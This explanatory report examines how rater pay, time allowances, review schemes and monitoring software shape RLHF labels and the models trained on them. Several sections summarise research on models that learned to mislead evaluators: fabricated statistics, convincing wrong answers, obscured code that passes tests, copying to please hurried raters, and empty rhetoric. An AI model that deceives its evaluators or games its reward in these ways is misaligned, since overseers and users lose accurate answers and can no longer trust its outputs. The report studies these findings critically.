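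*Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people check labels that an AI had suggested. The study varied how often the AI was wrong at the start, whether people had to correct its mistakes, and whether pay depended on performance. Performance pay had little effect on how well people did the work. This fits the small gain from an accuracy bonus in the earlier experiment on clear and vague instructions. Liu and colleagues' gold-item experiment on Prolific can't measure the effect of a bonus, because it offered everyone the same one.

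A bonus can't do much for raters who are already trying their best or who don't know enough to do better. But a piece rate or a short time allowance could still make them less accurate by hurrying them, as the Fujian factory experiment suggests. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment with preference labels.

### Training models on labels collected in different ways

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct test, though it varied the layout of the task instead of the pay. In the study, 917 people on Prolific labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. One put all the options on a single screen. Two asked about hate speech and offensive language on separate screens, each in a different order. The last two had people check up to 50 tweets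 for one label, then check the same tweets for the other. Each layout produced three judgments on each of 3,000 tweets.

People who saw everything on one screen applied each of the two labels least often. They called 51.6% of tweets offensive, compared with 54.4% to 59.0% under the other layouts. The single-screen layout also needed the fewest clicks. Some people may have ticked one box and moved on, but the layout could also have changed how they understood the question.

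The researchers then trained ten copies of BERT, an older language model often used to sort text, on the labels from each layout. They tested every copy on the same 750 tweets, using labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, the models trained on one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive tweets and on other tweets) of 77.2%. Models trained on labels from the other layouts scored between 79.2% and 80.2%.

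Training seems to have reduced some of the differences between layouts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the majority hate speech labels from any two layouts was between 0.48 and 0.60, while agreement between the predictions of the models trained on them was between 0.75 and 0.84. Random disagreement among raters would produce this pattern, since a model can't learn it.

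Kern and colleagues paid everyone a fixed hourly wage, so their study didn't compare incentives. But it shows that a seemingly small feature of the work can affect the trained model. They don't claim that any layout gave the right answers, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as hate speech.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which some raters were trained to judge an agent's behavior by the total reward it collected, and others by how far its decisions fell short of the best available. Reward functions learned from the second group's choices led to near-optimal behavior more often than those from an untrained control group. Those learned from the first group's choices led to comparatively poor behavior. A reviewer's corrections could affect a reward model in a similar way, but the raters' pay in this experiment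 didn't depend on following the rule they were taught.

### The summarizer that learned to copy

An early OpenAI experiment offers the best-known hint that raters' shortcuts can shape a model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, one of the company's first language models, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Workers hired through Scale AI chose the best of four summaries, and the final models learned from 60,000 of these choices. These models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news.

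The workers liked the result. The table shows how often they preferred one kind of summary to another.

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF model over the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source over the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| RLHF model over the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| RLHF model over one that first learned from human-written summaries | 80% | 74% |

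Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The instructions told workers to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. For the copying model, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only supported statements, compared with 11 and 20 for the model that had first learned from human-written summaries. A careful worker who followed the instructions would often have chosen the copied text.

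The researchers thought this couldn't explain why workers so strongly preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. They suggested that some workers mainly checked for copying because copying is easy to spot, so they could work quickly. The experiment didn't test this incentive explanation, since it had no second group with more time or different pay. The human-written summaries may also have been poor, especially on Reddit, which could explain the preference too.

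The task was also hard to judge. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the workers 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers' agreement rate suggests real disagreement even among people who knew exactly what they wanted. Their lower agreement with the workers could come from the workers' haste or from a different understanding of the task.

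The system collected labels while training the model, so by the time Scale AI identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The researchers concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches, which leaves time to check them.

### More convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs. The researchers paid people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers hired through Upwork had three minutes for each answer about a story, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program.

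| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments made without a time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, votes by users of Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest automatic tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

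"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (Wen et al., 2024) trained models with three different rewards, one of them based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. Under all three, evaluators' approval rose while the share of correct answers barely changed. Some trained models invented statistics to support a wrong answer. Incorrect programs became harder to read and could still pass every test the student evaluators wrote.

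The study rules out several explanations for the evaluators' errors. Each question had a right answer, so differences in taste can't account for them. Evaluators had relevant experience and earned more for correct judgments ($3 versus $1.50 on a story). They also didn't spend less time on the trained model's work. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

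Evaluators were under severe time pressure. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But the time limit was the same before and after training, so it can't by itself explain why evaluators did worse. It may have made the decline larger, but testing that would have required a comparison group with more time.

The time limits also applied only to the people who judged the finished models. One reward model learned from judgments people made without a time limit, and the programming reward used no human labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hurried raters taught a model to mislead.

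In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the training. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task never received the stories, and that the model in training received only the opening of each one. They estimate that 86% to 88% of examples didn't include enough of the story to answer the question, so on those examples the model could earn more reward only by sounding convincing.

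When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Accuracy also no longer fell as the reward rose. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the decline in the original experiment also depended on some other part of the setup. Chandna and colleagues reran only the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes and didn't repeat the tests with people.

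The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from a reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. On that reading, the experiment simulates raters judging an argument without reading the source, though this is extreme, since someone with three minutes can still look up a passage. Their reason also can't justify cutting the text shown to the model being trained, because a rater's haste doesn't stop a chatbot from reading the user's document.

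*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found the same gap between approval and honesty in a separate experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a test about products for sale, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. The experiment didn't compare evaluators working under different incentives, so any weakness in how they judged could be the cause.

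### Do labels record stable judgments?

Raters can also give unreliable labels when nobody is rushing them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between two chatbot answers in each of 20 pairs, taken from Anthropic's public dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw their chosen answer on a new page and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead. People noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and they first found it with photographs of faces.

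The reasons people wrote suggest that many of them remembered something. In 69 cases, the reasons fit the answer they had originally chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. In 42, the reasons defended the swapped answer, and in 71 they were too vague to tell. The page showed a single unlabelled answer, so people may have trusted that it was the one they had chosen. A missed swap shows that someone didn't notice or didn't object, which is weak evidence that the original choice was arbitrary. In ordinary rating work, the software saves the original choice and nobody swaps it.

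The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If the existing labels pick the better answer 75% of the time, the new participants would reach 56.1% agreement by picking it about 62% of the time. Haste could explain the low agreement, but so could answers of similar quality or a difference in the question asked. Wu asked which answer was better, while the original labels came from separate tasks on helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic also let the original raters apply their own ideas of what is helpful, which may explain some of the mismatch.

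In another part of the study, Wu reversed some of the dataset's labels at random and trained two small reward models on the result. The average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy was a poor sign of this damage, falling by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were wrong. Errors on close pairs did far more damage than the same number on clear ones, which is worrying because hurried raters seem likely to make most of their mistakes on close pairs. With half the labels reversed, the smaller model's scores partly followed answer length, and using them to choose among as many as 64 answers was no better than choosing at random.

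Ghafouri and colleagues searched an existing dataset, PRISM, for people who contradicted themselves. They found 44 cases where someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They judged that in 25 of the cases the person had no real opinion to report, and that in 14 the person had formed one on the spot.

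A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. When the raters who contradicted themselves most were removed, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, largely because the more consistent half rated harm 13 points higher on average.

The original verdicts weren't necessarily wrong. The consistent raters may have had stricter values. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent, whether or not they read the prompts. Removing the same number of people at random would flip some close majorities too.

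Inattention could also explain the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters could tell obviously different prompts apart. But someone can pass an easy check and still skim a harder item. The researchers themselves thought one PRISM rater, who gave 47 points to a chatbot that had only repeated the prompt, probably hadn't read carefully. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

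### How much of the chain each study covers

The table grades the studies by the links they tested.

| Study | Terms of work to labels | Labels to trained model | Trained model to behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Yes, accuracy bonus | No | No |
| *Bias in the Loop* | Yes, performance pay | No | No |
| Kern and colleagues | Layout only | Yes | Yes, for sorting tweets |
| *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* | Instruction only | Yes | Yes, for an agent's decisions |
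| Ziegler and colleagues | No | Partly, no comparison set of labels | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | No | Partly, no comparison set of labels | Yes |
| Wu | No | Yes, with artificial errors | Yes, for choosing among answers |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | No | No | No |

Only the first two studies varied an incentive, and they found little effect on accuracy. The others show either that people misjudge things or that models respond to the labels they learn from.

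Together, these studies would suggest that a piece rate changes a chatbot's behavior only if piece rates cause the kind of error the later studies tracked. The kind of error matters because random guesses are less likely to affect the trained model than a habit raters share.

### A proposed audit of raters' stress

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strained raters favor answers that validate a user's feelings, and they propose a way to test this on real preference data. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material every day. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

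The proposed audit would use timestamps, topics and, where available, raters' identities. If strain affects raters' judgments, their preferences should drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and raters at the same vendor should shift together. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable after the auditors accounted for topic, model version and guideline changes. The same records could show whether labels changed when a vendor altered its policies, although new guidelines introduced on the same day could also explain the change.

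They also make five predictions. Four concern finished models, and outsiders could test them by comparing, for example, how models answer distressed users and how they answer neutral questions. Those tests couldn't show whether raters' working conditions caused any differences between companies' models, because the models differ in many other ways. The other prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows as they see more distressing material. Testing it would require vendors to release records of what each rater saw and chose.

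## Which pay and review schemes do better, and what do they cost?

A developer that wants better labels can ask its vendor to change how it pays raters, how reviewers check their work, whom it hires, or how much of the work it gives to software. Nobody seems to have compared these options by training a chatbot on the labels each one produces. The evidence is mostly about how accurate people's work is, or how often raters agree with researchers.

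### Hourly pay and close contact

OpenAI changed how it worked with raters after the experiment that produced the copying summarizer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes paying raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. New raters received paid training, and on some training items they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours, and sometimes discuss disagreements on a video call.

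On one set of comparisons, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The raters also gave low marks to summaries that just copied from Reddit posts, although workers in the earlier experiment had strongly preferred such summaries. Better working conditions may explain some of that change, but the researchers had also rewritten the instructions, hired through more companies and selected the posts differently. For news articles, raters still preferred the first three sentences as a summary, and the researchers generally agreed with them after checking.

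Raters in this scheme still had to meet minimums for both speed and agreement with the researchers to get through training, and the researchers fired the weakest performers as the project went on. Raters therefore still had a reason to learn what the researchers liked. That was reasonable here, because Stiennon and colleagues had defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good.

The reward model still learned to favor longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

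Stiennon and colleagues call the method expensive because it took thousands of rater hours and a lot of researchers' time. If it took 5,000 hours at $15 an hour, the raters' wages would come to $75,000, or about $1.16 for each of the roughly 65,000 comparisons. A large vendor would find the researchers' time harder to supply than the wages. The paper's acknowledgements name 36 contractors, and a few researchers can get to know that many people, but not the tens of thousands who work for some vendors.

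A rater on an hourly wage can work slowly or do very little, which is presumably why OpenAI kept a minimum speed. Flat pay with occasional checks by a trusted evaluator would deal with the same problem without a timer.

### When a bonus for accuracy helps

In Ho and colleagues' main experiment, 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk looked for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Everyone earned a base payment of 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and some got the extra dollar regardless of how they did.

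Both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes than people on base pay alone. The accuracy bonus was cheaper because only some people earned it. Average pay was $0.97 with the accuracy bonus and $1.50 when everyone got the dollar, so each extra mistake found cost about 36 cents instead of 77.

An unconditional dollar worked even though the 2009 experiments had found that higher pay didn't make people more accurate. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers always suspect a client may reject poor work, and take more care when they have more to lose. They tested this by promising some people their base pay for finding a single mistake. Among those with no bonus, the promise reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5. A vendor that guaranteed raters' pay and stopped checking their work might see the same effect.

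The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. Targets of 25% and 75% both seemed to help, while a target of 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some people gave up. A five-cent bonus did little. The one-dollar bonus that worked was twice the base pay, so the scheme would be expensive for a vendor to copy.

Bonuses also made people more accurate at spotting differences between pairs of images, but had almost no effect on how accurately they transcribed handwriting or recordings of people with strong accents. People who spent longer did better in the two tasks where bonuses helped, but time and accuracy had no clear connection in the other two. Most of the handwriting was easy, and people without a bonus already got about 95% of the words right. They got only 75% right for the recordings, but listening harder apparently didn't help.

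This may explain why accuracy bonuses did so little in the labeling experiments described earlier. A bonus could persuade a rater to open the sources an answer cites, but it won't enable them to learn enough astrophysics in ten minutes to judge an answer about it.

Ho and colleagues recommend a small trial at fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better. For rating work, the vendor would need to lift the time allowance during the trial to see what effect an extra ten minutes has. It would also need some comparisons with known answers.

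Raters can game an accuracy bonus by exploiting how the vendor measures accuracy. A worker has to read an article to find 75% of its spelling mistakes, but a rater choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, and more often by picking the longer answer if the answer key favors length. Paying a little more for each correct item reduces the jump in pay at the pass mark, and checking raters against their own earlier choices removes the need for an answer key, but neither stops raters from judging answers by length.

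### Paying raters to skip

Most piece rates give raters a reason to guess when they don't know. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes it worthwhile to skip instead. In their example, a worker starts with ten cents, and the vendor hides three gold items among the tasks. Each correct gold item doubles the payment, up to a maximum of 80 cents. Skipping one leaves the payment unchanged, and getting any of them wrong reduces it to zero.

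Under this version, a worker should answer when more than 50% sure. That makes sense for a question with many possible answers, but in a choice between two, even a coin toss is right half the time, so raters would never have a reason to skip. To make raters skip unless they are at least 75% sure, a correct answer should multiply the payment by 1/0.75, or four-thirds. Keeping the maximum at 80 cents gives these payments:

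| Result on the three gold items | Payment |
|---|---|
| Three correct | 80 cents |
| Two correct, one skipped | 60 cents |
| One correct, two skipped | 45 cents |
| All skipped | 33.75 cents |
| Any wrong answer | Nothing |

A rater who is 70% sure of an item and answers it multiplies the expected payment by 0.7 × 4/3, or 0.93, so skipping pays more. At 80% the multiplier is 1.07, so answering pays more. A rater who answers every item by coin toss gets all three right one time in eight and earns ten cents on average.

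Shah and Zhou prove that only this rule both gets workers to skip questions below a chosen level of confidence and answer those above it, and pays them the minimum when every gold item they attempt is wrong. They tested it on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including image labeling and speech transcription. In each task, 35 people were paid the ordinary way, per correct answer, and another 35 were paid under the new rule. People under the new rule got a much smaller share of their attempted questions wrong, at similar or lower cost. When Shah and Zhou combined several workers' answers by majority vote, the new rule still led to fewer errors in most cases, although it produced fewer answers.

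Workers on ordinary pay had no skip button, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of the button. Shah and Zhou also call the results preliminary, because workers had little time under the rule to work out how to exploit it.

Under this rule, even a careful rater who is right on 90% of the items they answer would lose everything 27% of the time with three gold items and 65% of the time with ten. Many raters would probably skip items they were 80% or 85% sure of to avoid that risk. The vendor must also pay more than the minimum to people who skip every item. Shah and Zhou prove that otherwise, workers who knew nothing would have a reason to guess.

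Raters who can recognize gold items could answer only those three, skip the other 97 tasks in a batch of 100, and collect the full 80 cents. The rule also works only for questions with one right answer, which excludes most questions of tone and taste. For factual comparisons, it would at least show the developer which prompts its raters can't judge, provided someone better qualified then looks at them.

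### Reviewers who judge first

A reviewer who sees the rater's choice before forming an opinion may simply accept it. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with AI suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York, by choosing from a list of themes. Five people labeled each excerpt. Some participants saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw none.

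Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. One group saw them labelled only as "Suggested tags", with no mention of an AI, which put that group in a position fairly close to that of a reviewer looking at a stranger's work.

If reviewers behave the same way, hiding the rater's answer from them should make their verdicts more independent, but it would also lower raters' scores. A rater and a reviewer who are each right 80% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree on only 68% of pairs. A vendor that began blind review and kept a 97% target would have to suspend nearly all its raters.

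Blind review takes longer per task, because the reviewer has to do the whole task, but the vendor can blind-review fewer tasks. Redoing a tenth of the tasks from scratch takes as much reviewer time as spending one minute looking over every ten-minute task. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar by drawing 10% to 20% of each rater's comparisons from a shared pool.

Hiding a rater's choice from the reviewer does not stop the rater from catering to the reviewer's predictable tastes. A rater who knows that the reviewer likes long answers can still choose the long one. Drawing reviewers at random from a large group makes this harder, at least if their tastes differ.

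### Asking for reasons

When raters write down their reasons, reviewers can check those as well as the verdicts. A rater might write that the shorter answer is better because the longer one misses a drug interaction, and a reviewer who had overlooked the interaction could look it up. To keep the review blind, the vendor could ask the reviewer to record a choice before seeing the reason, then let the reviewer change it.

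Some employers already ask raters to explain their ratings. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay, a film and television worker describes grading a chatbot's replies to people's personal troubles from one to five and justifying each grade. Raters for NVIDIA's public dataset had a similar requirement. Neither case shows whether writing reasons improved the ratings.

People can also produce reasons for choices they never made, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed. A rater who picked the longer answer at a glance can call it "more thorough", or have a chatbot write a more convincing justification in seconds. Specific reasons are harder to fake without reading the answer, so asking for a quotation from it would probably work better than asking for an opinion. If that takes a minute, it adds 20% to a five-minute task, and raters will have less time to judge unless the vendor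 extends the time allowance to match.

### Appeals to someone who knows the subject

In the earlier example of a specialist rater, the honest choice passed 30% of the time and predicting the reviewer's mistake passed 70%. Suppose the rater can appeal to an expert, who overturns a share u of the bad marks. The honest choice now passes with probability

0.3 + 0.7u

This is above 70% when u is more than about 57%. An imperfect appeal system can therefore make honesty the better choice, but only if raters expect to win more than half the time on cases like this and each appeal takes little time and effort. An unpaid appeal that takes an hour would discourage most people, even if they were sure to win.

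Stiennon and colleagues offer some indirect support. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Many disagreements apparently arose because one person had missed something or read it differently. But people can also reach agreement in a discussion because one of them gives in, as a GlobalLogic rater said happened in her consensus meetings. Showing an appeal judge both arguments but not the names or job titles would reduce that risk.

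Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, having a lawyer spend fifteen minutes on an appeal costs $100. If reviewers mark down 100 of every 1,000 legal tasks and raters appeal 20 of those, the appeals cost $2,000, or $2 for each of the 1,000 tasks. Having the same lawyer spend ten minutes on every task would cost about $67,000.

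Some raters would appeal every decision in the hope of a lucky reversal. A vendor could limit this by allowing fewer appeals to raters who keep losing, without docking their pay.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Vendors and developers often throw out labels that disagree with the majority, or stop using raters who often disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding raters with lower agreement rates didn't improve their reward model. They also found that it was better to include labels raters had marked as less confident than to omit them.

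The test measured how well the reward model predicted other labels from the same project, so it couldn't have revealed a bias that all the raters shared. It does suggest that a developer gains little by treating every rater who disagrees with the others as careless.

A developer has to collect several labels on the same pair to see whether raters disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the majority of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one rater. Using three raters took three times as much labor, and the team usually preferred to spend the money on new comparisons. Extra labels are more worthwhile when the developer wants to know how raters' opinions divide and can train the reward model on that split instead of the majority's choice.

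Keeping dissenting labels won't produce honest dissent if the vendor still docks raters' pay for disagreeing. Vendors need to stop tying pay to agreement on questions of taste and, at the same time, use another check, such as gold items, to catch raters who click at random.

### Experts, checklists and the people who write them

Many developers now pay professionals to write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. For the question about taking ibuprofen with lithium, a pharmacist might require the answer to warn that lithium levels can rise and to suggest asking a doctor about another painkiller. A person or a model then checks each item. Someone with no training in pharmacy can see whether the warning is there, so the developer can apply the pharmacist's knowledge to every answer it scores with that rubric. An answer that lacks the warning loses those points even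 if it is long and well formatted.

The people who write and grade rubrics have incentives too. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers at Mercor and similar companies. Some write rubrics, some grade them, and some use them to score a chatbot's answers. Some also write the ideal answer, or invent prompts that the client's model can't handle.

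The pay can be good. According to Business Insider, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said on a podcast in 2025 that his company paid an average of $95 an hour, while rivals such as Scale AI and Surge AI paid about $30. He had an obvious interest in making Mercor look better. Dzieza spoke to a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and to a former journalist he calls Katya, who enjoyed her first project and said it was "like having a real job".

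But nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, demands rose, time allowances shrank and pay fell. A retail expert who wrote prompts designed to defeat a model saw her time allowance per task drop from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the time-tracking software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they couldn't answer, and then had another chatbot make the prompt sound more human.

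A $50 hourly rate falls to about $22 when a task takes eight hours but counts for only three and a half. A professional in that position faces the same choice as the Telus worker with five minutes of credit, but with more money at stake.

A carelessly written rubric can also do more damage than a careless preference label. If the pharmacist forgets the warning about lithium, every answer scored against that rubric can get full marks without including it, and training will favor whatever earns the listed points most easily. A hurried writer may choose items that graders can tick quickly, such as whether an answer mentions a particular word. The person who grades the rubric should catch these problems but also has a time allowance.

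Paying writers for prompts that defeat the model also means their work gets harder as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 was lucky to manage one. This gives writers a reason to look for odd prompts that happen to defeat the model, even if no real user would write them.

None of these interviews measured the quality of the rubrics, so they don't show that rubrics produce worse models than simple comparisons. A rubric can make a grader's job easier and more objective, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the time and expertise of its writer, whose working conditions can get worse in the same way as a rater's.

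### Software that counts typing

Mercor requires many workers to install Insightful, a program that records what they do on their computers. A former television producer, whom Dzieza calls Chris, said it tracked his working time to the second. Time it classed as unproductive could come off his pay, and if he stopped typing for a few minutes, it asked whether he had been working.

Companies told Dzieza that they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. Some contractors do use AI. In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* reported that several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing so. But careful rating often involves several minutes of reading without touching the keyboard, and a program that treats this as idle time discourages the work the developer is paying for.

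Workers can also turn Insightful off. Chris saw colleagues admit in the group chat that they had gone over the time allowed for a hard task, and by the next day they were gone. He began reading his instructions with Insightful off, and if he ran over the time allowed, he turned it off again and finished the task unpaid.

This costs him money and gives the vendor false information. If a task takes five hours and he logs three and a half, managers may conclude that three and a half is enough, or even that they can cut the allowance again. Raters who log their time honestly then look slow compared with colleagues who don't.

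### Projects that close overnight

Katya's first project at Mercor paused two days after she joined and ended a few days later. On another project, managers announced new tasks in the chat and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. When work can run out this quickly, even a well-paid expert has a reason to rush, because there may be no tasks left after the first.

In November 2025, Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people labeled Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited thousands of them to a new project that paid $16 for what workers said was the same job. The new project's group chat had no help channel or team leaders, so workers had nobody to ask about the instructions. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that contracts can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

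Dzieza traces much of the pressure to how developers buy data. A developer orders a batch, tests it, then asks for something slightly different. The new instructions make each task take longer, but the vendor has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or tells people to hurry. A contract that lets the price rise when the instructions change would remove that reason to cut pay or rush raters, but the developer would pay more.

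Short projects also weaken the best reason to work carefully without supervision, which is the hope of keeping the job. A rater who expects the project to end next week gains little from a good reputation there, and confidentiality rules can make it hard to use that reputation to find other work.

### Automatic raters and automatic reviewers

The cheapest option may be to use fewer human raters. In September 2025, WIRED reported that internal documents appeared to show GlobalLogic using its raters' work to train a system that would rate Google's AI answers automatically. Such a system would not itself be under pressure from pay or speed targets. But it could still learn any shortcuts the raters shared, and would then apply them to far more answers than the raters could have rated.

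Another option is to let an AI suggest a label and ask a person to confirm it. This took longer in a study by Schroeder and colleagues, who had expected it to save time. People averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Some of the extra time probably went on answering a question about how useful the suggestions were, which only the second group had to do. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their work and did no worse on the questions that tested basic understanding.

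GPT-4's suggestions changed what the data seemed to show. People working alone gave four excerpts the label for basing vaccine decisions on data, while people who saw the suggestions gave it to 19. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, its labels scored 0.47 against those of people working alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. A vendor that tested an automatic rater this way could conclude that it was ready to replace people, when those people had mostly been copying it. To avoid this, the vendor needs some raters who never see the suggestions.

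Schroeder and colleagues paid people to label a set number of excerpts and didn't vary the terms. They suggest testing whether different pay would make people approve suggested labels faster. A tight time allowance seems likely to have that effect, since accepting a plausible label takes less effort than replacing it.

A vendor can also have an AI review the raters' work. This is cheap enough to do for every task, and should work well for simple rules, such as whether an answer contains a banned word. When the AI reviews judgments of quality, raters can predict what it will approve, and aim for that, more easily than they could with a group of human reviewers.

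Different people have different habits, and some of these cancel out. The reviewer described earlier reads carefully half the time and otherwise picks the longer answer 80% of the time. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that A, the shorter answer, is better. If half the reviewers favor long answers and half favor short ones, and the rater doesn't know who will check the task, A passes 58% of the time and is the rater's best choice as well as the honest one. If one AI reviews everything and favors long answers, A passes only 43% of the time, the average of 66% when the AI reads carefully and 20% when it goes by length. Every rater faces this same bias on every task, so what one rater learns about it helps all the others.

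Raters may not need trial and error to learn how to match an AI reviewer, because they can ask another chatbot. GPT-4 and Llama, a model from Meta, matched each other's labels more closely than either matched those of people working alone, with a score of 0.62 between the two models. If a public chatbot makes the same choice as the vendor's AI reviewer on 80% of pairs, a rater who copies the chatbot will pass 80% of the time without reading anything. By comparison, the honest rater who was 70% sure passed 66% of the time, even with a careful human reviewer.

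A vendor could make better use of an AI reviewer by having it choose which tasks a person should check, and basing raters' pay only on that person's independent judgment. The vendor would also need to have people check a random sample of the tasks the AI had approved. Otherwise raters could avoid human review by giving answers the AI is likely to approve.
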